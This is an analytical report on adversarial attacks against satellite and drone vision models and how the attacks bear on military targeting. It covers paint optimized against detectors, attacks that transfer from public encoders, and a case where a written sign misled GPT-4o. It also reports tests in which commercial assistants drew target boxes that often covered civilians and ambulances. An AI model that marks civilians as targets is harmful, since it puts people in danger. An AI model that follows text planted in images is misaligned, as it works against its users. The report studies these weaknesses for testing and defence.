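Older single-task systems have a similar weakness. Developers often take a network pretrained on ImageNet and retrain part of it on overhead images. Bai, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing*, attacked such classifiers using only the public ImageNet network, without knowing the task or the retrained weights. They searched for a small perturbation that drives a chosen group of that network's neurons towards a high activation value. Accuracy dropped by 48% on one dataset and 60% on another.

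Sharing a public encoder was already a risk before satellite foundation models appeared. It is unclear whether the newer models are easier or harder to fool than the older ones, because studies that run the same attack on both seem to be lacking.

### Altering the file or the ground

All of these attacks change the image file. A satellite operator's employee could do this, as could a reseller, someone who breaks into an archive, or a user who uploads images to an analysis service. An outsider who controls only a building or a vehicle could not. Digital signatures would make changes detectable only if the attacker made them after the image was signed.

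An attacker who places a physical patch on the ground can only use patterns that the sensor can resolve. At 30 centimetres per pixel, each pair of light and dark stripes must be at least 60 centimetres wide. A patch of 30 by 30 pixels would be 9 metres wide at that resolution and 300 metres wide at 10 metres per pixel. A low-flying drone can capture much finer patterns, so patches are more practical against drones than against satellites.

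The atmosphere weakens a pattern further. To a first approximation, the sensor records

y = T · r + P

where r is the light from the ground, T the share that gets through the air and P the light that the air itself scatters into the sensor. If haze lowers T from 0.9 to 0.6, the contrast between two parts of the pattern falls by a third. The sun's angle also changes the brightness of sloping surfaces and casts shadows across the pattern. An attacker can optimize over many such conditions, as with printed patches, but has to give up fine detail to do so.

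Extra spectral bands make physical attacks harder. Green paint may look like grass in a colour image, but healthy plants reflect near-infrared light strongly and many paints do not. A physical attacker has to choose materials that give the right values in every band the model uses, whereas someone with access to the image file can edit all the bands directly.

The artificial clouds and warm air have no obvious physical equivalent, because nobody can hold a chosen cloud in place. A smokescreen could hide a site, but its shape would be largely random, so its effect on retrieval would probably be closer to that of the unoptimized clouds.

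Physical attacks on other systems have been more realistic. Su and colleagues mention hot and cold blocks that people can wear to fool thermal detectors. Bai and colleagues describe physical attacks on drone-based object detection and a study that used satellite metadata to simulate a physical attack digitally. No one seems to have tested a real pattern on the ground against a satellite foundation model.

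### Radar and repeated passes

A printed pattern that fools a camera usually has little effect on radar. The radar echo depends on the shape, roughness and electrical properties of a surface, and the wavelength is typically several centimetres or more, so a thin layer of ink hardly changes it. To change the echo, an attacker needs metal reflectors, absorbing material or a different shape. Fooling a camera and a radar at once therefore requires two kinds of deception that work together.

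Using radar does not protect a model from an attacker who can edit the image files. Bai and colleagues cite a study in which standard white-box attacks worked on both optical and radar images. Fu and colleagues cite an attack on radar target recognition that models how objects scatter microwaves, which could make the changes more realistic.

Repeated satellite passes also help the defender, but only if the system compares images. A building that disappears from one image and returns in the next should be checked. However, orbits are predictable, so an attacker on the ground can prepare for each pass. An attacker with access to the archive could also alter images from several dates.

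### Defences for overhead images

*Universal Adversarial Defense in Remote Sensing Based on Pre-trained Denoising Diffusion Models* (July 2023) adapts diffusion purification to remote-sensing images. It predates some of the strongest attacks on DiffPure, so a purifier for satellite images still needs testing against such attacks.

Adversarial training has had some success in mapping. In *Demotivate adversarial defense in remote sensing* (2021), it reduced the average loss of overlap under attack from 12.5% to 6%. The attack looks weak, because undefended networks usually lose far more. The paper also concludes that a network works better in unfamiliar places with more training data but not with adversarial training, and that the extra data doesn't protect it from attacks.

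Fu and colleagues list further defences. One reconstructs the parts of a drone image that a patch hides, and another, for radar, filters out information irrelevant to the target's class. They mention no adaptive tests of either.

Against artificial clouds, Han and colleagues suggest checking whether the search returns the same texts after a harmless edit of the image. If R is the set of texts found for the original and R′ the set found after the edit, the proposed warning score is

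1 − |R ∩ R′| / |R ∪ R′|

Their results suggest that this check would cause many false alarms, since blurring clean images changed the first result in 83% to 97% of cases, depending on the encoder. The clouds, by contrast, kept most of their effect after mild blurring, compression and resizing. An attacker who knew about the check could also look for clouds that produce the same weather texts before and after the edit.

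## What foundation models change for military perception and targeting

Militaries use vision models to search drone and satellite images for vehicles, ships and people, often while an enemy is trying to mislead them. Public accounts don't always name the type of model. The best-documented model on a strike drone is a small closed-set detector. Most of the evidence on foundation models comes from demonstrations and tests.

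### What is in use

Project Maven is the US Defense Department's main programme for finding targets with computer vision. By February 2024 its algorithms had located rocket launchers in Yemen and ships in the Red Sea, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). Maruccia reports in *The US Department of Defense is using ML algorithms* that such algorithms had also helped identify targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria. Both accounts describe the software only as computer vision or object recognition.

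CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* lists target recognition, tracking and navigation on the final approach as uses of AI in Ukraine, but adds that these systems typically don't find, select and attack targets entirely by themselves. Cost has been an obstacle. One soldier quoted in Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Ukraine's AI Drones Aren't a Breakthrough Yet* would rather have three standard drones than one with AI on board.

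The Hornet, a US-made attack drone that Ukraine has used since spring 2026, also divides the work between operator and drone. RFE/RL reports that the operator selects an object, which AI may have flagged, and the drone then attacks it without further steering. According to Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, citing The Telegraph, the developers trained the software on thousands of hours of video of Russian vehicles. That suggests a specialized model but doesn't establish its design.

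The Swedish company Scaleout Systems has disclosed that its drone ran YOLOv8 Nano, the smallest version of a common closed-set detector, on an inexpensive Nvidia computer board during a test in the snow. It claims the drone processed 30 frames a second with a delay of about 30 milliseconds. In a separate demonstration with a munition from BAE Systems Bofors, small vision models found and ranked targets, and the drone attacked an armoured vehicle without a communication link. Neither event had led to a NATO order or to use in combat, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*.

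The startup Scout AI has tested much larger models. TechSpot reports that in a closed military test in California, a model with more than 100 billion parameters planned a mission and delegated parts of it to models with about 10 billion parameters on a ground vehicle and a drone. The system found and destroyed its target. One success in a staged test is very weak evidence of how the system would perform against deception.

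Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) shows that commercial assistants will also draw boxes around targets in drone images, most of which showed computer-generated scenes. In response to plain requests, Kimi K3.1 Pro marked at least one target 79% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 71% and GPT-6 Astra 6%, according to Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*. The boxes often covered civilians and ambulances, but Vals AI did not specifically evaluate accuracy or establish how the models would perform in a deployed weapon. An Anthropic spokesperson quoted in NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* said today's most advanced systems aren't reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons.

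### Striped trucks in Ukraine

In late May 2026, Ukrainian channels published pictures of Russian army trucks painted in black and white stripes. The pattern resembles the "dazzle" camouflage of First World War ships, which made it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's course and speed. The stripes on the trucks are probably meant to keep drones such as the Hornet from recognizing them.

Two specialists told RFE/RL that this could work. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy said that the patterns would certainly affect a detector whose training images did not include them. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas agreed, but expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly. Developers would need thousands of images of painted vehicles to retrain the classifier, and the Russians could then change the paint, forcing them to retrain it again. A truck with swirls instead of stripes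 had already appeared.

Others are sceptical. Ukrainian analysts cited in UNIAN's *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны* say that dazzle camouflage worked against optical rangefinders but makes almost no sense against machine vision. Russian military bloggers have doubts too, and one quoted in iDNES.cz's *Rusové nasadili na frontě „zebrovozy". Věří, že kamufláž je ochrání před drony* wrote that the paint would help only if the trucks drove in the middle of a herd of zebras.

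Neither side of this dispute cites a measurement of the effect, and none seems to have been published. Vesti.bg reports that one monitoring group located 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May, but strike counts can't settle the dispute. A useful comparison would need to count how many striped and plain trucks the drones passed and how many of each the software flagged.

There is somewhat better support for an earlier Russian measure, laying tyres on the wings of bombers in 2023. The following year, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that "a lot of computer vision models" had difficulty identifying a plane with tyres on its wings. Libertad Digital's *Rusia resucita un truco de la I Guerra Mundial* (2026) presents this as confirmation that the tyres confused Ukrainian cruise missiles, but Moore's remark, as quoted by RFE/RL, was about vision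 models in general.

The effect of paint also depends on when the drone uses recognition. If the software has to recognize a truck before an operator notices it, unfamiliar paint could cause the software to miss it. Once the operator has selected the truck, a tracker may only need to follow the same patch of the picture from frame to frame, and bold stripes could make that easier. Libertad Digital describes software that must confirm a valid target before the final dive, so paint could still interrupt the attack at that stage. It is unclear from public accounts which of these methods the Hornet uses.

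### New paint and optimized paint

The stripes are new to the detector, but nobody has reported that the people who painted them used a model to compute the pattern. An optimized pattern is a different threat. In *TACO*, Dimitriu, Michaletzky and Remeli (2025) used simulation to optimize a military truck's paint scheme against YOLOv8, then tested it on five other detectors. The table shows average precision on a scale from 0 to 1, with a box counted as correct at an overlap of at least 0.5.

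| Paint | YOLOv8 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | FCOS | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One colour | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Ordinary camouflage | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Random pixels | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Optimized on YOLOv8 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

Random paint, which was just as unfamiliar, changed the score by at most 0.06 on any detector. The optimized paint lowered it by 0.38 to 0.72. Most of the drop therefore came from the optimization, even on detectors not used in the optimization.

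This doesn't show that stripes are harmless. From a distance, random pixels blend into a nearly uniform colour, while broad stripes remain visible. The detectors had been trained on COCO, whose photographs show civilian trucks in many colours, but a military detector that has to tell army trucks from civilian ones may rely much more on paint.

The transfer results are also a smaller problem for a drone than they appear. DETR still detected the optimized truck in 32% of images and FCOS in 55%, while DETR detected the plain truck in 67%. A drone that processes 30 frames a second has many chances to detect the truck as it approaches, though a detector that misses it in one frame tends to miss it in neighbouring frames too. The test covered distances of only 5 to 35 metres, used one truck model and was run entirely in simulation.

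### Where foundation models could help

Foundation models have their strongest case when vehicles are painted in unfamiliar ways. CLIP handles sketches and odd views of everyday objects much better than classifiers trained on ImageNet alone, so a detector with similar training might still recognize a truck painted with stripes. Targeting is harder because the system also has to decide whether the truck belongs to an army. CLIP is much worse at fine distinctions, such as those between aircraft types, than at recognizing common objects.

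Broader recognition can also increase the danger to civilians. De Cubber told RFE/RL that a detector trained on military buses should not generalize to school buses. Defense One (2024) argues that foundation models do well where false positives do little harm, but that a false positive in targeting could kill an innocent person.

In a hypothetical example, 100 military and 1,000 civilian trucks use a road. A narrow detector flags 70 of the military trucks and 1% of the civilian ones, so 10 of the 80 trucks it flags are civilian. A broader detector flags 90 military trucks and 5% of the civilian ones, so 50 of the 140 it flags are civilian. The broader detector finds more military trucks, but about 36% of the trucks it flags are civilian, compared with 12.5% for the narrow one.

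An operator can also change the prompt without retraining the model. Adding "truck with black and white stripes" takes seconds, while Humphreys's retraining cycle needs thousands of images. The gap may be smaller in practice. Scaleout claims it can adapt a small model trained in the desert to a city within a day, according to 24tv.ua's *Шведский стартап разработал малую ИИ-модель для автономного распознавания и атаки целей дронами*, which relays Ars Technica. That claim is about new surroundings, though, and Scaleout has an interest in making it.

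A new prompt is only a few words long, so it could be sent over a radio link too weak to carry new model weights. Without any link, a drone keeps its old prompt. In TechRadar's *'Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity'*, Scaleout's chief executive explains that the company's disconnected units similarly keep running their last approved model. Changing the prompt also changes which civilian vehicles the detector flags, and nobody will have measured the error rate for wording an operator has just written.

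Against optimized paint, a new prompt is a weaker remedy, because an enemy can optimize one pattern against many prompts.

Developers can also start from an adversarially trained encoder. This helps against small changes to the image file, but paint can change a pixel by far more than 4/255 or 8/255. Robust encoders also lost much more of their captioning performance in fog than the original CLIP, a serious drawback in smoke and dust. The option is not exclusive to foundation models, because a developer can also build a closed-set detector on a robust encoder.

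### Where they could hurt

An enemy can download the weights of many foundation models and use them as surrogates, but the same is true of YOLOv8, which served as both surrogate and victim in the truck simulation. The risk depends more on how much the fielded model differs from the public one. A small detector retrained on secret footage may differ considerably from the download, while an open-vocabulary detector used as published is identical to the attacker's copy. High transfer rates against commercial assistants show that secrecy offers limited protection, though those attacks edited the image file and did not have to work in a real scene.

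Shared encoders are a stronger objection. Suppose a pattern fools each of two systems with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their failures. It fools both with probability

p² + ρ p(1 − p)

If two systems each fail with probability p = 0.3, the probability that both fail is 9% if the failures are independent and 30% if they always coincide. Two drones from different manufacturers that use the same encoder may be close to the second case. Closed-set detectors can share faults too, since many developers start from the same public weights. Foundation models probably make the problem worse because operators adopt them to avoid extensive retraining.

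Text is a new attack channel mainly against multimodal assistants. In the CHAI experiments, a sign could make GPT-4o identify a civilian car as a police car. A closed-set detector doesn't follow written instructions, but it can still rely on the shapes of letters. De Cubber suggests that a detector of Russian vehicles may have learned to rely on the "Z" that many of them carry, which an enemy can paint over or put on something else.

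The lack of a confidence score is mainly a problem with grounding models. Without a score, a developer can't require stronger evidence before a strike than before a reconnaissance report. Even with a score, a detector can assign high confidence to a wrong identification when it encounters paint or objects absent from its training data.

### Fitting a model onto a drone

A drone at 20 metres a second covers 0.6 metres during Scaleout's reported delay of 30 milliseconds. If a large model took two seconds, the drone would cover 40 metres. Memory is also limited. The weights of a model with 10 billion parameters take up 20 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 5 gigabytes at 4 bits. UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets* reports that Vals AI regards delay and limited onboard computing as obstacles to using general-purpose assistants for live targeting.

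Developers can shrink a model by quantization, which rounds each weight w to a multiple of a step size s:

w′ = s · round(w / s)

Rounding changes each weight by at most half a quantization step, so the compressed model usually behaves much like the original, and a perturbation computed on the original is likely to keep working. Rounding also masks gradients, but an attacker can compute them on the unrounded model.

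Distillation instead trains a small model to reproduce a large model's outputs, but only on a chosen set of images. If none of them shows an oddly painted truck, the small model may not recognize one, losing the broad recognition that was the reason for choosing a foundation model. It can also lose robustness to attack unless the developer includes attacked images in the set.

The truck simulation used YOLOv8X, a much larger version than the Nano model on Scaleout's drone. Its result therefore indicates the kind of failure to expect on such a drone, but not how often it would occur.

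Foundation models may have more influence as labelling tools on the ground than on the drone itself. Hale (2026) reports in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* that the company Enabled Intelligence will use 500,000 hours of drone video to train targeting models. At one frame a second, that is 1.8 billion images, far more than people could label by hand. UA.News reports that Vals AI considers mass labelling of combat video a more immediate risk than live targeting. If a labelling model misses striped trucks, they will be background in the training data, and the drone's small detector may learn to ignore them even though the drone does not run the foundation model.

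### When sensors have to agree

Thermal cameras record heat from the engine and are largely unaffected by the colour of the paint, as Libertad Digital notes. Adding one should therefore help against stripes, but how much depends on the rule for combining the sensors. If the visible-light detector misses a truck with probability m₁ and the thermal one with probability m₂, independently of each other, then the system misses it with probability

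1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) if both must find it

m₁ · m₂ if either is enough

Suppose each sensor normally misses 10% of trucks, independently of the other, and paint raises the visible-light sensor's miss rate to 60%. The combined miss rate then rises from 19% to 64% if both sensors must detect a truck, and from 1% to 6% if either one is enough.

False alarms show the opposite pattern. If each sensor wrongly flags 5% of civilian trucks, the strict rule flags 0.25% of them and the lenient rule 9.75%. A commander who requires agreement in order to protect civilians therefore makes trucks easier to hide, because the enemy only has to defeat one sensor.

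Agreement between sensors is more useful against decoys. RFE/RL reports that Russia has painted outlines of aircraft and submarines on its bases to attract missiles. Flat paint doesn't give off an engine's heat, but a decoy with a heater would be harder to reject. The calculation also assumes that the sensors fail independently, which is less plausible if one shared encoder processes both images or if smoke blocks both cameras.

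### What the operator sees

Humphreys told RFE/RL that a person can easily detect the disguise of a striped truck, but this helps only if the person looks at the truck. An operator who checks only the boxes a model draws around detected objects can reject false detections but won't find targets the model missed. If the model flags 40 of 100 trucks, the other 60 remain undiscovered even if the operator reviews those 40 boxes perfectly.

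The Hornet's design could let one operator oversee several drones, making it less likely that anyone watches the full image from each. Developers also face pressure to show operators less. Jonathan Atwood, a former US Army officer who now heads a technology company, argues in Shephard Media's *Advances in AI sensing technology reshape how UAV operators interpret battlefield data* that developers need to simplify what soldiers receive and "reduce the cognitive burden". If a simplified display leaves out the image around a detection box, the operator loses much of the evidence that the box is wrong.

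Military officials often cite human review as the safeguard. Maruccia reports Moore as saying that every step involving AI in her command's operations ended with human validation, and a spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence initiative, told RFE/RL that a human always authorizes drone strikes. Review can fail even without enemy deception. Albeu, citing Bloomberg, reports that outdated intelligence and excessive reliance on the Maven Smart System contributed to the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. This account is second-hand and doesn't show that a vision model made the error.

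An open-vocabulary detector could help an attentive operator by letting them search the same image again with different words. A multimodal assistant could also explain its choice, but if its encoder's representation of the scene is wrong, the explanation will probably make the wrong bounding box more convincing.

### Testing before purchase

ARI's policy paper *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) treats vulnerability to attack as a design problem that operators can't correct once a system is in the field, so it calls for certification before the government awards a contract. Certification will matter more if deception becomes routine. The US Army's new concept of operations already makes deception a primary task for uncrewed vehicles, according to *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* (Trevithick, 2026).

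Two programmes from DARPA, the US military's research agency, are relevant to such tests. GARD developed defences against deception and tools for evaluating them, and SABER aims to build a red team that can attack AI-enabled battlefield systems as an enemy would. The most useful experiment for choosing between a closed-set detector and a foundation model would show both the same vehicles in standard paint, in new but unoptimized paint, and in paint optimized separately against each model. It would test the compressed versions that run on aircraft, count civilian vehicles flagged by mistake, and let the attackers try again after the defenders retrained a model or changed its prompt.
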